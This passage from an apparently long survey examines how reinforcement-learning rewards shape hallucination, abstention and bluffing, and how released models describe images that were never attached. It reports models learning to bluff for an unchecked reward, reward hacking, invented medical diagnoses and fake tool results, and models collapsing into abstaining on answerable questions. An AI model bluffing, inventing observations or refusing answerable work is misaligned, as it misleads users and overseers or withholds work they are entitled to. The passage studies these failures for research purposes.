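| PopQA | 55.2% | 22.3% | 40.2% |
| GPQA | 27.5% | 49.4% | 60.9% |

The abstentions were selective, but some replaced correct answers. After training, the model correctly answered about 18% of all PopQA questions, down from 20%, and about 44% of all GPQA questions, down from 49%. When the instructions required an answer, accuracy was almost the same as before training (20.6% on PopQA and 48.8% on GPQA), so training had not removed the model's knowledge.

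In short biographies, the model wrote an average of 13.6 factual claims instead of 30.0, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. But Chen and colleagues found that when the penalty for drift was too weak, the model wrote very short, uninformative responses, which are an easy way to avoid contradictions.

Another gap is that the check tests only for contradictions, so a made-up detail that none of the web pages mention can still earn the full reward.

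### When a model abstains on everything

Rewards for abstaining can make models abstain too often. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two models on multiple-choice medical questions with an added "I don't know" option. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, while the reward for abstaining varied. The break-even column is calculated from these rewards.

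| Reward for abstaining | Break-even probability | Granite (2B) abstains | Qwen3 (4B) abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

When they had to answer, untrained Granite was right 46.8% of the time and untrained Qwen3 67.5%. Granite's abstentions jumped when the break-even probability rose above its average accuracy. For Qwen3, the break-even probability never exceeded average accuracy, and abstentions rose gradually. The percentages are rough because there were only about 100 test questions, but Granite's jump from 7% to 78% is far too large to be noise. Ideally, Granite would have abstained only on the questions it was likely to get wrong, but with a reward of 0.3 it abstained on every question.

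The opposite failure occurred on open-ended mathematics problems, where Granite abstained on 0.03% of problems before training and on none afterwards, because GRPO can't reinforce a response that the model never gives. When Jha and colleagues first used supervised training to teach Granite to say "I don't know", it abstained on 39% of the problems after reinforcement learning, but got only 35% right, compared with 66% without the supervised training.

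In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the term "abstention trap" for when a model stops answering altogether. They applied the same reward as *TruthRL* to Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. With a batch size of 64, the smallest they tried, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct soon abstained on every question. All rewards were then equal, so learning stopped. With larger batches, accuracy dropped early in training, but the model still answered some questions.

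They trace the problem to groups that contain wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answers, where an abstention always gets a positive advantage. These were the most common groups that provided any training signal about abstaining, so the models learned to abstain before they could improve their answers.

Their remedy is to change the reward from group to group:

- If at least one response in the group is correct, correct answers earn 1, and both errors and abstentions earn −1.
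- If none is correct, abstentions earn 1 and errors −1.

For the first part of training, half of the questions use an ordinary reward for correct answers instead, so that the model improves its answers before it learns when to withhold them. When all questions used the ordinary reward in this part, the model stopped abstaining, and the second part of training couldn't reverse this.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
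|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Fixed three-way reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| *KARL* | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

*KARL* produced more correct answers than the fixed reward, but also more errors. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it gave 26.3% correct and 24.2% wrong answers, compared with 11.9% and 5.1% under the fixed reward. Which is better depends on how heavily errors count. If each error cancels out one correct answer, the fixed reward did better with this model.

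The changing reward would also work poorly for blanked images, because it treats a question as answerable if any response in the group is correct. One lucky guess of 70 would make the triangle problem count as answerable, and the honest abstention would then earn −1, like a wrong answer. Gao and colleagues designed the rule for factual questions, where a correct answer usually reflects knowledge rather than a lucky guess.

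### An objection to penalties as training rewards

The break-even penalty calculation shows which behavior earns the most reward, but not whether training will find that behavior. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that it may not. They call their results a "dynamical caveat" to the argument of Kalai and colleagues.

Suppose a correct answer scores +1, a wrong answer −4.5 and an abstention 0, and a model gets half of its questions right 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. Answering beats abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 82%, so the model should answer the easy half and abstain on the hard half. The average score for answering is +0.45 on an easy question and −3.4 on a hard one. If the model can't yet tell the two apart well, updates that discourage answering hard questions also discourage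 answering easy ones. Because the losses on hard questions are much larger than the gains on easy ones, the model moves toward abstaining on both.

One would expect the model to recover once it has given up on the hard questions, or the penalty for drift to pull it back. Che and colleagues show why neither may happen. If the model answers with probability a, the effect of the reward on the decision to answer is proportional to

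a × (1 − a),

and so is the pull of the drift penalty. When a is 0.5, this factor is 0.25, but when a is 0.001, it is about 0.001. Both forces therefore fade together as the model stops answering. In the example, the average reward meanwhile rises from about −1.5 toward 0, which looks like progress on a training curve.

This kind of collapse can happen only if answering every question loses points on average, an update for one question affects others, and the model sometimes abstains during training. In the example, lowering the penalty to 1 would remove the first condition, because the break-even probability would then be 50%, below the average accuracy of 55%.

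An experiment tested the theory with Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions. The model had to begin each response with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for abstaining. On 500 new questions that the model could answer, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When the model had to answer, it still got between 94% and 97% right, so it hadn't forgotten the answers. In control runs without rewards for the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering fell just as quickly and took more than 6,000 steps to recover.

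In GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards can cancel the size of the penalty. If one of five responses gives an answer and the other four abstain, the answer gets an advantage of +2 if it is right and −2 if it is wrong, whether the penalty for an error is 1 or 4.5. When answers are this rare, training reinforces answering whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right, even if the developer chose a penalty meant to raise that threshold to 82%.

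Under the theory, a penalty doesn't always lead to collapse. *TruthRL* avoided it, which Che and colleagues attribute partly to its low penalty of 1 and to training data on which answering may not have lost points on average. The second reason is uncertain because the untrained Llama model in *TruthRL*, answering from memory, was right on only 47% of the test questions it tried to answer, yet after training it still answered 55% of them. Che and colleagues also built their question mixtures to meet the first precondition and used only Qwen2.5 models in their experiments.

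Their objection applies to penalties as training rewards and leaves the proposal for benchmarks intact, because scoring a finished model doesn't change it. For training, they suggest that the model always answer and also report its confidence c, a number from 0 to 1. The report earns

1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This score is highest on average when c equals the true probability of being right. A model could also earn full marks by answering wrongly on purpose with a confidence of 0, so correct answers need an additional reward. The developer then hides answers with low confidence from users. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this method led to answers on 98% of the test questions, with an accuracy of 94%.

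For the blanked triangle, such a model should report low confidence in its answer of 70. That would warn the user, but the reward would still not depend on whether the reasoning claims to have seen a 40-degree angle.

### A sure reward for an unchecked claim

When a model can say "I don't know", the safe option is also the honest one. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) study the reverse case, where the model can earn a sure reward by bluffing. Suppose a model must say whether a computer program is correct. If it says the program has a bug, it must give an input on which the program fails, and a checker can test this. If it says the program is correct, no test can fully confirm the claim, and the model gets the reward without a check.

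Let b be the payment for the unchecked claim, r the payment for a bug report that passes the check, and p the probability that the model's report passes. When a program does have a bug, calling it correct always earns b, while trying to demonstrate the bug earns p × r on average. A group of responses therefore favors the honest attempt if

pr/b > 1.

If p is 0.77, for instance, r must be at least 1.3 times b. The three-way reward fits the same formula if we add L to each of its values, so that abstaining always receives L and a correct answer receives 1 + L. The condition then becomes L < p/(1 − p).

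Bottman and Oblomkov tested this threshold in seven setups, with models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Most of the runs used logic puzzles, in which the model decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. The model received b for claiming that it follows, even without a proof. To receive r for saying that it doesn't, the model had to list everything that does follow. No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as giving the honest verdict at most 20% of the time. Most runs with pr/b well below 1 did collapse.

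Just below the threshold, the outcome depended on whether the model's attempts improved before they died out, which Bottman and Oblomkov call a race. With pr/b = 0.95, bluffing earned more reward at first and honest verdicts became rarer. But the checker rewarded only valid attempts, so the model got better at them, which raised p from 0.77 to about 0.87 and pr/b to about 1.06. All four runs recovered and ended with honest verdicts in 68% to 85% of cases.

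To test this explanation, they replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded the honest verdict at random. Whether or not the attempt was valid, the lottery gave r with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate, so both rewards had the same average value at the start. Unlike the random rewards for mathematics discussed earlier, the lottery still favored one type of answer over another, but it gave the model no reason to make better attempts. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, every lottery run collapsed. Of the runs with the checker, five survived, two ended in between and two collapsed.

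The abstention runs, on grade-school mathematics, showed a similar margin. The model's initial accuracy was 70.1%, which gives a break-even penalty of 2.3. The model kept answering when the penalty was about 3 but stopped when it was about 9. Bottman and Oblomkov ran no lottery here, so they can't confirm that the model kept answering at 3 because its accuracy improved.

Training also shifts the threshold through questions on which the unchecked claim is true. When a program really is correct, the model learns to say so, and at first this makes it say so about buggy programs too. The full condition for an update to favor honesty is

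pr/b > 1 + κ,

where κ (kappa) measures this pull and p gives more weight to questions on which the model still gives both verdicts. κ shrinks once the model reliably recognizes correct programs, so a run slightly above the threshold can dip before it recovers. In one run with pr/b = 1.25, the model reported only 26% of the buggy programs after ten steps. When it trained on buggy programs alone, the figure was 92%, but by step 30 it called every correct program buggy as well.

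Raising the reward for honest reports has a limit for the same reason. With pr/b = 3, the two programming models ended up calling about half of the correct programs buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov recommend starting with a generous reward and reducing it once the model's success rate has risen. On the harder logic puzzles, three runs that started with a generous reward and ended with a low one stayed at least 67% honest. Three that started with the low reward fell to between 4% and 15% honest, and ended between 20% and 47%.

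They also tested whether the collapsed models could still tell true claims from false ones. Before reinforcement learning, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to detect whether a statement follows from the rules. They then applied the unchanged probe to ten collapsed models. Given one statement that follows and one that doesn't, the probe still ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time, although the models now said that nearly every statement follows.

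Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the models still represent the truth and are bluffing. The ranking supports the first claim, but training also shifted the activations, so the probe with its original cutoff classified 55% to 98% of the statements that don't follow as following. The network still contained the information needed for an honest verdict, but the experiment doesn't show whether the models used it when they gave a false one.

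## Tests of released models when the image is missing

Anyone can test whether a released model makes up missing information by asking it about an image without attaching one. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude that were current in late 2025. They wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to license plates, and sent them as text only. On average, the models confidently described the nonexistent images more than 60% of the time. Asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each with fitting anatomical details. Gemini 3 Pro said a crowd had exactly "ninety-eight people".

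Asadi and colleagues call it a "mirage" when a model acts as if it had received a picture that was never attached. They reserve "hallucination" for made-up details in an otherwise real situation, such as an extra object in a picture that the user did attach. The distinction matters little for the study of rewards, because reasoning that relies on a nonexistent image is made up whichever term is used.

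Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing medical images, 200 times for each of five kinds of image. "Normal" was a common answer, and so was no diagnosis, but most answers named a disease, including heart attack and melanoma. The researchers wrote in the prompts that one image was attached, so the tests resemble a failed upload more than a user forgetting the file.

### Why the rates differ so much

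A Carnegie Mellon University study found that models invented answers far less often. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) reports that Siddharth Vohra, a master's student there, collected about 11,700 responses from Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini to questions about missing chest X-rays, brain scans and skin photographs of 12 simulated patients. The models pointed out that the image was missing about 82% of the time and invented a diagnosis in the other 18%, or roughly 2,100 responses. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports higher mirage rates, from 57.3% to 75.0% for 14 models, on a test set that also included unrelated, blank and noisy pictures.

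Much of the difference probably comes from the prompts. When Asadi and colleagues told the same models to base their statements on "the visual evidence in the data", most of the rates rose to between 90% and 100%. The models noticed missing images more often in the companies' chat apps than through their APIs, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question removed the chat apps' advantage.

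The studies also measure different things. Asadi and colleagues had GPT-5 check each response for mention of a missing image or any sign of uncertainty, and counted every response with neither as a mirage. Under this rule, the one-word answer "Saturn" is a mirage even though it describes nothing. A refusal to give medical advice that doesn't mention the image is also a mirage. The Carnegie Mellon figure measures invented diagnoses. It also covers only medical questions, and developers may have trained their models to be more careful on these than on questions about birds or floor plans.

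Vohra's results also suggest that the models based their inventions on the description of the patient. Claude diagnosed melanoma in nearly every response to a 65-year-old white man asking about a mole, and GPT-5 named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, for about 77% of young Black patients with chest X-ray questions. These shares fit an overall rate of 18% only if the inventions were concentrated in a few combinations of model and patient, or if the percentages leave out responses without a diagnosis. Either explanation is consistent with guessing from the description. If diseases in an answer key also vary with age and race, such guesses would match it more often than random ones, and training would reward them more often.

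### Right answers without the images

Asadi and colleagues also tested four models on six public benchmarks with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

These figures don't measure invention, for the reasons given at the start, and the instructions for the multiple-choice benchmarks required the models to pick an option. The figures also include what random picking would achieve, which is half of the yes-or-no questions in VQA-RAD, the radiology set. For three of the other benchmarks, the paper gives enough detail to apply the correction for chance that Ye and colleagues used:

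| Model | Benchmark | Without images | With images | Share kept | Share kept, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | MicroVQA (microscopy) | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| GPT-5.1 | MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| GPT-5.1 | MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | MicroVQA | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
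| Gemini 3 Pro | MMMU-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

The paper claims that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. Its own counts contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, where the images added 36.7 and 39.9 points. The models get much of their accuracy from the text, but Gemini 3 Pro clearly uses the images as well.

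To make the test fairer, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left only 23% to 26% of the questions. However, three models guessing independently at random would eliminate 49% of five-option questions (1 − 0.8³) and 58% of four-option ones, so many of the removed questions may well require the image. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, below the 20% expected from random guessing. This could happen if the model often sticks to the answer it would have given from the text alone, because the filter removed the questions where that answer was right.

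Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays. On ReXVQA's private test questions, the model did better than all the leading image models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones, even though none of the visual details in them were based on an image.

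This training was supervised, but the result matters for reinforcement learning because it shows how much the wording of a question set can reveal about the answers. If a developer used these questions with a rule-based reward, the model would be rewarded for many correct answers that did not depend on the X-rays.

### Acting as if there were an image and openly guessing

To find questions that can be answered without their image, benchmark developers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with simply leaving the image out. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks in the table when it was told that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. It did better without this notice in 23 of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, worse in five and equally well in two.

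The notice made a difference, which suggests that a mirage is more than a guess in different words. Asadi and colleagues conclude that the model has two modes of answering. When it guesses openly, it seems to reason cautiously from the text of the question. When it acts as if there were an image, it also seems to use patterns that it doesn't mention, such as regularities in how the benchmark's writers construct questions, and it presents the result as something visible in the picture.

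A rule-based reward doesn't distinguish honest guesses from invented observations, so training favors whichever succeeds more often. Suppose a model acts as if the diagram were there half the time, and is right in 45% of those attempts, and guesses openly the other half, and is right in 40%. GRPO would give the invented observations an average advantage of about +0.05 and the open guesses about −0.05. The effect is small, but it would recur on every such question and favor the less honest response.

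The experiment doesn't establish that training works this way. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, while Asadi and colleagues compared responses to two different prompts, and only for one model. The notice also did more than inform the model about the image. It included instructions to rely on its knowledge and write down a reason, and it contradicted an earlier instruction to answer "based on the provided image(s)". Scores can be sensitive to details like these. For example, Gemini 3 Pro became more accurate without images on two benchmarks when the prompt merely named the benchmark, possibly because the name helped it recall similar questions.

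### Looking for mirages in the activations

A model could also ignore an image that is present and answer as it would have without it. Since the response may look the same either way, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) searched for signs of this inside two open models in *Mirage Probes*, the 2-billion-parameter Ovis2.5 and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. They asked each question with and without its image. They labeled a model's response to the image "mirage-like" if it gave the same answer in similar words both times, and "non-mirage-like" if it said it couldn't answer when asked without the image. To keep a probe from merely learning which topics go with which label, they rephrased every question four times and looked for pairs with the same image and opposite labels.

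Linear probes trained on these pairs identified the label correctly in 65% to 75% of cases for Ovis and 57% to 72% for Qwen, depending on the benchmark, compared with 50% by chance. A classifier using only the words of the responses reached 58% to 67% for Ovis and 45% to 59% for Qwen. The activations therefore seem to contain some information about mirages that the wording doesn't, though for Ovis on MedXpertQA the probe beat the word-based classifier by only about one percentage point.

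Another type of probe used the difference between the activations with and without the image, and it was right 71% to 97% of the time. The labels come from the same comparison, which makes this accuracy less impressive. A response that says the image is missing will produce different activations from one that describes the image, so the probe can partly detect how Ben-Levi and colleagues assigned the labels. The labels are also approximate. If a model correctly reads 40 degrees from the triangle diagram but would have invented the same number without it, its well-founded answer is labeled mirage-like.

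Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages are two phenomena. In "textual biases", the model goes straight from the wording to a likely answer. In "spurious images", it builds a false image internally and answers from that. For the triangle problem, a model with a textual bias would answer 70 because such problems often have that answer, while a model with a spurious image would represent a diagram with a 40-degree mark and then calculate 70. Removing giveaway wording from the data might eliminate the textual bias but leave the spurious image.

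Their evidence for the spurious images is indirect. The probes worked best on VQA-RAD, and according to GPT-5-mini, 98% of the mirage-like cases there involved questions that a person couldn't answer without the picture. For MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, the figures were 58% and 50%. They also measured how much a question's text helps the model:

log P(right answer | question) − log P(right answer | "What is the answer?").

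For Ovis, the average was +1.20 on MMMU-Pro and +0.30 on MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD, so the text of the radiology questions made the right answer less likely. Ben-Levi and colleagues infer that the model must have used something other than the text. But a mirage-like response only has to be the same with and without the image, and it can be wrong. A habit of answering "no" to a certain kind of radiology question would also produce identical responses and could make the right answer less likely, without any internal image. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two mechanisms as a hypothesis and say that testing it would require changing the activations and seeing how the answers change.

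### What developers report

Developers publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a model before release, and some of these tests involve missing inputs. OpenAI removes the images from CharXiv, a benchmark about charts in scientific papers, and measures how often the model answers anyway. In another test, every call to the web browsing tool returns an error. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has the results for o3 and GPT-5, and its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later, has the results for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All the results are for the reasoning versions of the models.

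| Model | Missing image | Broken browsing tool |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 9% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.1% (lenient format), 34.3% (strict format) | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% (lenient format), 88.8% (strict format) | 9.1% |

GPT-5 did much better than o3, but by GPT-5.2 most of that improvement was gone for missing images, though results for broken tools stayed good. OpenAI attributes part of the increase in failures to prompts with strict formats, such as "Only output an integer", which don't let the model say that the image is missing. This explains why GPT-5.2 did much worse with strict formats than with lenient ones, but not why the failure rate also rose from 34.1% to 54% with lenient formats. The earlier jump from 9% to 34% is harder to interpret because the earlier system card doesn't separate the formats, so the test may have changed.

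A rule-based reward that accepts only a number creates the same conflict between format and honesty. Training with such rewards may therefore make models more likely to answer when a prompt demands an integer, but the system card doesn't test this.

Results for Anthropic's models improved over a similar period. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, Anthropic used 500 prompts with missing attachments or other content and 500 that called for tools the model didn't have. Mythos Preview made something up in 6.2% of the missing-content cases and 15.2% of the missing-tool cases, compared with 19.2% and 38.2% for the best earlier Claude models. Claude Opus 4.6 made something up in 74% of the missing-tool cases, and earlier models often wrote out fake tool results as if a program had run.

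Results in more recent system cards are mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to "hallucinate inputs". But on factual questions without web access, it abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right and more wrong answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 is worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for information that may be missing in conversations about health. A model can evidently get better at noticing a missing file while becoming more willing to answer when it lacks knowledge, so one rate can't be inferred from the other.

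### Which stage of training is responsible

A released model has been pretrained on text, trained on images, given supervised training and usually put through several kinds of reinforcement learning. Testing it can't show which of these stages made it describe absent images, and researchers have proposed different causes. Asadi and colleagues suspect the joint training on images and text, during which a model that has learned strong patterns from text can often predict the answer without using the picture. Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect reward hacking during reinforcement learning, which would make mirages a direct result of hallucination-inductive rewards, but they didn't test this.

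*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) suggests that mirages come from a gap in training. If every training question comes with its proper image, the model never learns what to do without one, and it answers as if it had filled in the image from the question. Additional training with mismatched images eliminated mirages on blank images, but not fully when the model received the wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's scan. After this training, the model also sometimes refused to answer questions about valid images. The results show that further training can largely remove the behavior, whatever caused it.

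The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 is suggestive because OpenAI trained both with reinforcement learning. OpenAI writes that models can learn deception during this stage when tricking a grader earns a high reward. For GPT-5, it removed important content, including images, from some training tasks and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The behavior a developer rewards may therefore matter more than whether it uses reinforcement learning at all. But rewarding these admissions was only one of many changes between o3 and GPT-5.

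A better test would give the same questions, without images, to one model immediately before and after reinforcement learning. Several experiments meet some of these conditions. Shi and colleagues found that models abstained less after reinforcement learning, but they used written mathematics problems. Pang and colleagues found slightly fewer invented objects after training for accuracy, but the images were present. Zhang and colleagues blanked the images and tested the same models before and after training, but reported only accuracy. If they still have the responses, they could count those that acknowledge the blank image, those that contain an open guess and those that describe a diagram that isn't there.
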